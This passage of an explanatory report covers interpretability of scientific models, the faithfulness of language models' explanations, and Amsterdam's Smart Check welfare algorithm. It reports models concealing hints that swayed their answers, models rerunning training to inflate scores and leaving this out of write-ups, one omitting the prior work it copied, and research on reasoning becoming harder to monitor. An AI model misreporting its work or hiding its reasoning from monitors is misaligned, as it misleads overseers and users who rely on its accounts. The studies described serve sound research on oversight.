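| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably predicts the disease better than guessing. But with 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to establish that it predicts the disease better than methylation. The combined model scored 0.51 on data from Parkinson's patients, which suggests that it does not simply detect any disease that damages the brain.

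The model could also be using fragment length as a shortcut. For example, if clinics had stored patients' blood for longer than other people's before processing it, that alone might make the fragments differ. The test on a second group makes it less likely that a quirk of the first study explains the result, but it would not expose a problem that both studies shared. Goodfire says that its methods reveal what drives the model's predictions, and that only experiments can show whether this reflects the biology of the disease.

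Other researchers still need to confirm the result. Goodfire said that tests on larger groups were under way, but its *Life Sciences* page still cites only the one independent group. On the same page, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is a strong claim to base on 25 people.

### Genetic variants and the tree of life

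The strongest later example is probably a project by Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic, published in April 2026. The researchers used the internal workings of a genomics model to predict which genetic variants cause disease. Goodfire says the method achieved the best results so far on 839,000 variants in ClinVar, a public database of variants and their reported effects. The company also released predictions with readable explanations for all 4.2 million variants in the database.

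Unlike the Alzheimer's test, this far larger one measures how well the method agrees with conclusions that geneticists and laboratories have already reached and recorded in ClinVar. Where they have reached no conclusion, the explanation that comes with a prediction is a hypothesis for a laboratory to test. The project has therefore produced many possible findings, and experiments are needed to show how many are real.

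In work published in *Nature*, Goodfire also examined Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, and found that its internal activity arranges species along a curved surface that matches the tree of life. Biologists already knew the tree, so they learned more about Evo 2 than about evolution, but recovering a known structure is good evidence that the method can find real ones. In August 2025, Gujral, a researcher who had studied protein models in a similar way, told MIT News that people might one day learn new biology by examining the internal workings of much more powerful models. If others confirm the fragment-length result, it would be an early example of this.

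### Where the methods can go wrong

These methods can find only what they are designed to look for. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that a single direction can represent, so they would have missed any that the network stores in a more complicated way. Prima Mente used only DNA from regions where methylation differs between the relevant types of cell, so the classifier could not have detected a signal in other regions. The researchers recognised what the nine features had in common because fragment length is easy to measure. If the features had tracked a property nobody had thought to measure, the researchers might not have been able to interpret them.

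Most features remain unnamed when researchers apply a strict rule for naming them. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that folds proteins, compared the model's features with 562 properties of individual parts of proteins and 8,714 properties of whole proteins. Only 13.7% of the features in one version matched a known property well enough to get a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained control. Yet the features together preserved almost everything the model needed. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity with a reconstruction from the features, its accuracy score on protein functions fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. Even a correctly named mechanism needs further testing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats a mechanism found in a model as a precise hypothesis, which still has to be tested on new data or by experiment.

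By contrast, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a protein model in which all 16,384 features have detailed biological descriptions, written by the language model GPT-5. The two models differ, but so do the standards for counting a feature as described, since a language model asked to describe a feature will nearly always produce a description. Researchers often test a description by whether a language model can use it to predict when the feature will be active. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this confuses the quality of the description with the clarity of the feature, because a poor result may mean only that the description was bad. Somebody has to check the description against the feature itself, as with the written guides to the Riemann proof.

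We may learn nothing about the world from a correct label. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the orbits of planets. The models predicted accurately but had not learned Newton's laws, so nobody could have recovered the laws by examining the models. Posner and colleagues also cite work on single-cell models, in which the models' internal circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. They conclude that researchers should build models around causes from the start, because no later analysis can extract a mechanism that a model never learned.

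That objection matters less for diagnosis than for treatment. Fragment length could help doctors detect Alzheimer's even if it plays no part in causing the disease, just as a falling barometer helps people predict a storm without causing it. But a company that wanted to design a drug would need to know why the fragments differ.

### Whether people can learn everything a model has learned

Some researchers now think that neural networks are much more readable than they look. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, reconsiders the standard evidence that single neurons encode unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. He reports that ordinary improvements to the network's design made 99 to 100% of the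 neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. A follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons in language models can also be described concisely and that their behaviour is predictable.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Even someone who had read millions of accurate descriptions, covering every neuron, might not understand the model as a whole, just as Creel's reader checks every case of a long proof and still cannot see how they combine.

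In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. This suggests that the network plays well partly by using something other than the concepts in chess books. People may still be able to learn what that is, since Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero and the grandmasters' scores improved.

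A better argument for the sceptics is that some knowledge may be impossible to summarise. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in enormous tables. Some of the wins take hundreds of moves, and strong players can't find a plan in them. There may be no plan, only a very large number of positions in which one move happens to work. If a protein model's accuracy depends on thousands of small regularities of this kind, a person could read them all and still be unable to remember or use them.

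The optimists can reply that people can learn a concept without having words for it. The grandmasters learned from examples, and chess players could invent a name later if the idea proved useful. This reply works for knowledge that is unfamiliar but compact, which excludes the tables. Nobody knows how much of what scientific models have learned is like the tables.

For a particular task, researchers can at least measure how much a simple explanation leaves out. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% success rate, or 97% when combined with protein markers. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.78 for fragment length, which is a different measure. If researchers tested Pleiades and the 11-input model on the same few thousand new patients, any advantage Pleiades had would come from something it had learned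 that the 11 inputs did not capture.

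## Whether a language model's account of its own work can be believed

Studying a network's internal workings is slow, but a language model will explain any result within seconds when asked. The explanation is often fluent and correct about the subject, though it may not accurately describe the process that produced the result. Researchers can test this by tracing what happens inside the model, or by introducing a cause and checking whether it appears in the explanation.

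### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers identified features in the model's internal activity and traced which features influenced which others.

Researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. The first estimates the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The second finds only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised table. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

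When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the trace showed that it had used the same two routes as before. The full paper, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, attributes the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, which describe carrying the 1. It learns to add through a separate process, as training adjusts its weights towards right answers.

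The researchers also confirmed that the last-digit feature affects what Claude writes. The feature is active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so the computation may involve more than the two routes.

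Claude's answer misdescribes how it added the numbers, but it is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 = 95, and anyone who can add can check it. The true account would be less convincing, because a reader would first need to know how accurate Claude's rough estimate is.

In a more worrying case, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that would lead there. Such steps can make a wrong answer look well supported. Claude's account can also be accurate. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had used the square root of 64, and the trace showed that it had.

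### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing takes hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a faster test on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hints that had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account is not necessarily reliable.

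Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints.

Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other language models voted on the cases where it found none.

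| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

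The two figures differ most for the professor's hint. The models apparently nearly always mentioned the professor, but in about half of cases they presented the answer as if they had reached it for other reasons. A reader of such an account would know about the hint but not that it had changed the answer.

As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged Young's hints 69.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria were broader, and the model may have changed between the studies. Such a score therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

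Some of the switches were probably accidental, which would make the models look less faithful than they are. In a sixth condition, Young added no text and only moved the target answer to the first position, and the models still switched to it 186 times. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table were also accidental, and the models mentioned the hint in none of them, then the models mentioned the hint in about 50% of the switches it caused, instead of 35.5%.

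A cruder word search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what users read. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A chain of thought is informative partly because models have needed it, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. Models now need it less. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's design also improve this unwritten reasoning. Other parts of training can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become less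 useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has also found in its tests of new models that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

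If this continues, even an entirely true chain of thought will cover less of the model's work. Training may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its eventual output in its chain of thought. On three benchmarks, this made the model's behaviour easier to predict from its reasoning. But a chain of thought can make a model's behaviour easier to predict even if it doesn't describe how the model decides what to do.

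In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that reason in words with models that reason in internal numbers. Their ability to detect that a model had relied on a hint depended more on the task, and on how much access they had to the model's internals, than on whether the model reasoned in words.

### Write-ups of failed research

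Models now write up research projects, and people may act on what they write. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a new way to train language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a technique human researchers had recently developed in which a model learns from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen SDPO, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to beat a strong older method.

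After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Yet both write-ups made the work look successful, partly because both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until some scored well by luck.

Suppose a method has no effect and the true score stays at 50, but chance makes the scores of individual runs vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5. A reader who sees only that run will think the method works, because they don't know to allow for the other nine. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

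The models were more candid in their working records, which showed that both had recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. They did not find the write-ups directly untrue, but the write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

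Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Astra didn't mention SDPO or any other earlier work behind its method in its account, although it had searched the code for "SDPO". This was only one research task, but readers most need an accurate account in cases like this.

### People misreport their reasons too

People can also fail to notice a hint that influenced them. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to hold both at once, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within a minute. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that his hint had helped, and one psychology professor instead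 credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed this and similar experiments in 1977 and added their own. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause rather than by observing what went on in their minds. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well.

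In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold machines to a double standard. People accept a judge's stated reasons without asking for a description of the brain activity behind the ruling, and Zerilli and colleagues thought that similar reasons should often be enough from a machine. They suspected that the double standard comes from overestimating how transparent human decisions are.

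### When an unfaithful explanation is good enough

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, apply a similar argument to science. In their view, a scientist's explanation needs to let colleagues assess a claim, see where they disagree with it and build on it, but it doesn't need to record how the scientist thought.

Kekulé's idea of a benzene ring may have come from a dream, but chemists could test it by counting compounds, without knowing anything about the dream. If benzene is a ring of six equivalent carbon atoms, replacing any one hydrogen atom with a given substituent should produce the same compound, and replacing any two with that substituent should produce exactly three different compounds.

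A model's explanation can be useful in the same way if people can check its claims without relying on the model. Carrying the 1 passes this test. An AI-written guide to the Riemann proof would also pass if mathematicians compared it with the Lean code and found that it matched. The complaint about a double standard therefore seems right for explanations of findings.

But scientists also report what they did, and that report has to be accurate. They may not know where an idea came from, but they are expected to know how many experiments they ran and which results they left out. Readers can't work these facts out from the argument. A human researcher who hid the reruns would have misled readers just as Sol did, so objecting to Sol's write-up is not a double standard.

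A model's account of its work can be easier to check than a person's, because the computer it works on can log every run automatically. Somebody still has to compare the log with the write-up. Owen and Bye point out that a model is less useful if people have to check all of its research carefully.

Judgements are harder to check than calculations. Suppose a model ranks applications for research grants, and its explanation for ranking one highly is that the methods are good. The methods may be good, but the university's name may still have decided the ranking. The explanation can't settle this, however carefully it is read, but the funding agency could change the name, leave everything else the same and run the model again, on thousands of applications if necessary. This test, which uses the same logic as the hint experiments, would show whether the name made a difference, but not why.

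The agency could not run the same test on a human reviewer, who would remember the first reading. Holding machines to a higher standard can be reasonable because they are easier to test. Testing them also matters more, since one model may rank every application in a country, while a biased reviewer sees only a few.

### Groups of models as critics

Singer and Garzino Demo propose that groups of different models could supply the explanations that a single model cannot. The models would criticise one another's proposals, and the transcript of the debate would serve as the explanation. One model might point out an assumption another had left unstated, or an uncertainty it had not mentioned.

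They argue that a model's criticism of its own work is not an independent check, because the criticism comes from the same training that produced the error. If the training data lacked information about a chemical interaction, the model would probably overlook it in its criticism too. They therefore want groups to include models with different training data and designs. Some groups would try to replicate a result without seeing how the first group reached it.

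This could have helped in Epoch AI's test. A critic could have asked how many runs it took to get Sol's best score and found the number in the logs. But the critic would have needed access to the logs, since Sol's write-up contained no sign of the reruns.

How much a group of models helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models follows a misleading hint 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will follow it in 2.7% of cases (0.3³). If they always follow the same hints, all three will follow it in 30% of cases, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable.

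The evidence so far suggests that real models fall between these extremes. Young tested 12 models from nine developers, and each followed the hints between 20% and 45% of the time on average. These averages don't show whether the models went wrong on the same questions, but developers can't assume that another company's model will resist a hint that misled their own. Singer and Garzino Demo base their case on research into human groups and on mathematical models, so their proposal still needs to be tested with AI systems. Researchers could begin by giving write-ups like Sol's, with the logs, to a group of differing models and counting how often the group detects the reruns.

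## Amsterdam's attempt at an explainable welfare fraud model

A language model's explanation of its answer can describe a method it never used. An organisation can rule this out by choosing an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to see how each input affects the output. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, the year the public learned that the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, with disastrous results. Smart Check was interpretable and the city tested it carefully, but in live use it was still biased and no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation.

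### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scheme began in 2005, and the tax authority enforced its rules harshly. In 2013 the authority adopted a partly self-learning "risk classification model" to identify applications likely to be inaccurate or fraudulent. Officials suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected and investigated them, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

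The model only chose whom to check. The rules then allowed officials to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill, and families could suddenly owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, so not every family in the scandal had a high score.

An official reviewed each application that the model selected, but saw only the score, not what had raised it. The official therefore couldn't tell the family why their application had been selected, although Dutch law requires public bodies to explain their decisions. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

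Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The number of victims is now in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims. The finance ministry replied that nobody could draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

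Compensation payments are continuing. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handles about 300 claims a month and would need to handle at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, raised the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

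### How Smart Check scored an applicant

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

Smart Check would make the first selection in place of the caseworker. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since recipients have to repay money they were not entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a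 year.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe in *InterpretML*. One of them is Rich Caruana, who had described the pneumonia model with the misleading rule about asthma. An explainable boosting machine has a separate curve for each input, and the curve gives the number of points that each value of the input adds or subtracts. For a yes-or-no question, the points add up like this:

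ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here p is the risk score, b is a starting value, and f₁ is the curve for the first of Smart Check's 15 inputs. Training starts with flat curves. The program adjusts the first curve very slightly to reduce the model's errors, then the second, and keeps cycling through all of them. Some explainable boosting machines also have terms for pairs of inputs, which people can read as a grid.

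Smart Check's inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The applicant and all the points in this example are invented:

| Input | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.30 |
| Assets | €4,000 | +0.25 |
| Addresses on file | 3 | +0.35 |
| Earlier welfare applications | 1 | +0.15 |
| The other twelve inputs together | | −0.10 |
| Total | | +0.35 |

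A total of 0.35 gives a risk score of 1/(1 + e^−0.35), or about 0.59. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56, so this one would go to the investigators. If the applicant had only one address, worth −0.05 points, the score would be 0.49 and the application would not be flagged.

This breakdown is the calculation itself rather than a post-hoc explanation, so it is certain to be faithful. It is less satisfactory as a reason for a decision. The applicant could show that one of the addresses was a clerical error. But if all three were real, the only evidence against them would be that people with three addresses had more often had faulty applications in the past, with no explanation of why.

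### Safeguards and objections

The city left gender, nationality and age out of the inputs, along with details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. It assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also described the model in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. *Researchworthiness*, the register's entry, says one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. Staff would learn not to trust the model too readily.

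Few public bodies test their models this thoroughly. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems used in employment and welfare. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

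Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates. They persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but still opposed the model. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and should stop. It called the model "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. That figure excludes honest mistakes, which Smart Check was also meant to find, but those are a weaker reason to inspect someone's home. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought that fear of another scandal meant the council would never have agreed.

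Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought the problems could not be fixed. He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. City councillors had no vote on the project and learned of it only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot.

### Removing the bias in testing

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so its standard for a suspicious application came from the judgements of city staff, which the city admitted were partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that a model trained on such data would reproduce old biases. The data also included little about the applications that caseworkers had let through, so the model had few examples of what they had missed.

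The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
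| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

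A model usually cannot be fair by every measure if a larger share of applications is faulty in one group than in another. Suppose 470 of 1,000 applications from one group are faulty and 600 of 1,000 from another, and a model flags 60% of the faulty applications and 30% of the sound ones in both groups. It will wrongly flag 159 applications in the first group, about 36% of its flags there, and 120 in the second, or 25%. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

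To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to their sound ones, and did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In the city's tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

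De Zwart warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole might leave a bias against, for example, migrant women. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people before the correction, and that this gap grew afterwards.

The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

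### The live pilot

The pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. (The Algorithm Register dates it to April to July, and Lighthouse Reports to June to August.) Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigation than the ones caseworkers had flagged before. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The original model had been biased in the opposite direction. Journalists also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

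Smart Check probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% was the true rate in the pilot and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would have meant about a 9% chance that an application needed investigation. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold, which might have made the flags right more often. The pilot therefore shows that Smart Check failed as the city had set it up, but it doesn't rule out that a corrected version would have done better than caseworkers.

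The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 were wrongly flagged. Even an unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large about once in 13 such pilots. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about another year to test and improve it.

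Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Amsterdam chose an explainable model over more opaque ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The best-known case for such models is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), which argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

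Rudin points out that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which. It may also use different information from the model. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in US data, so a separate model could often predict a defendant's risk score from race even if the original system never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it accused the COMPAS risk score of depending on race.

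Complicated models are also more prone to clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 14% for Smart Check's 15 inputs. Opaque scores are hard to combine with other facts, too. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

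Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate on data that come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age or income. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it much more. For predicting rearrest in one Florida county, COMPAS did no better than three rules based on age, sex and past offences. Nori and colleagues compared explainable boosting machines with XGBoost, a popular opaque method, on five datasets. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the explainable model scored 0.928 against XGBoost's 0.922 for predicting income, and 0.975 against 0.981 for detecting credit card fraud.

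Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### What a readable model could and could not reveal

Smart Check supports part of Rudin's case. The Participation Council could argue about particular inputs and get one removed. Journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would treat that person. Rotterdam's model, by contrast, used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023), which obtained the model and its inputs. The city investigated the 10% of its welfare recipients with the highest scores. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) report that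 an independent committee judged the XGBoost method behind Rotterdam's model too complex to explain to the people it selected.

But finding Smart Check's bias required counting the wrong flags in each group. Nobody could have found it from the model's curves alone, because nationality was not an input and so had no curve. The model could still be biased if, for example, migrants tended to have more addresses on file. Researchers can do the same kind of count equally well with an opaque model, as they did with chest X-ray networks. The count for Smart Check depended on the city collecting the outcomes. Journalists could repeat it because the city ran their tests on its confidential data and returned the totals.

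A simple model can also do harm for years if nobody examines it. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities, including Amsterdam, spent two decades using a "fraud scorecard" made up of a spreadsheet and a short program. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* calls its results random and prejudiced. Rudin's proposed ban would not have prevented the scorecard's use, though she doesn't claim that a readable model is automatically a good one.

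A readable model also can't settle whether the government should score people at all. One of the three rules that match COMPAS predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. Anyone can understand that rule, but people will still disagree about whether a court should hold a defendant's age and sex against him.

The Dutch committee would allow risk profiling in welfare under strict conditions. It wants cities to combine algorithms with random samples, which would also show what caseworkers miss. It accepts age and missed appointments as inputs, but rejects postcode, gender, number of children and how assertive someone seems. It would be more lenient toward checks meant to help people correct mistakes rather than treat them as suspects. Amnesty International and de Zwart think governments should not use AI for such decisions at all. De Zwart asks why the city does not build an algorithm to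 find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

### Since the pilot

Amsterdam has gone back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that their selections were biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, regards this as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. By March 2025 Bodaar had ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants again. The city has also abolished the Participation Council, following a proposal from December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), and has since set rules for an advisory council.

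Other Dutch programmes have stopped. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. Rotterdam suspended its model, and the government announced an end to projects that looked for benefits fraud neighbourhood by neighbourhood, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024). In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported under *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

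Halting the models does not remove bias from later decisions. In October 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that an internal analysis at UWV, the national employee benefits agency, had found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. The agency's board had held the analysis since December.

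## A refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

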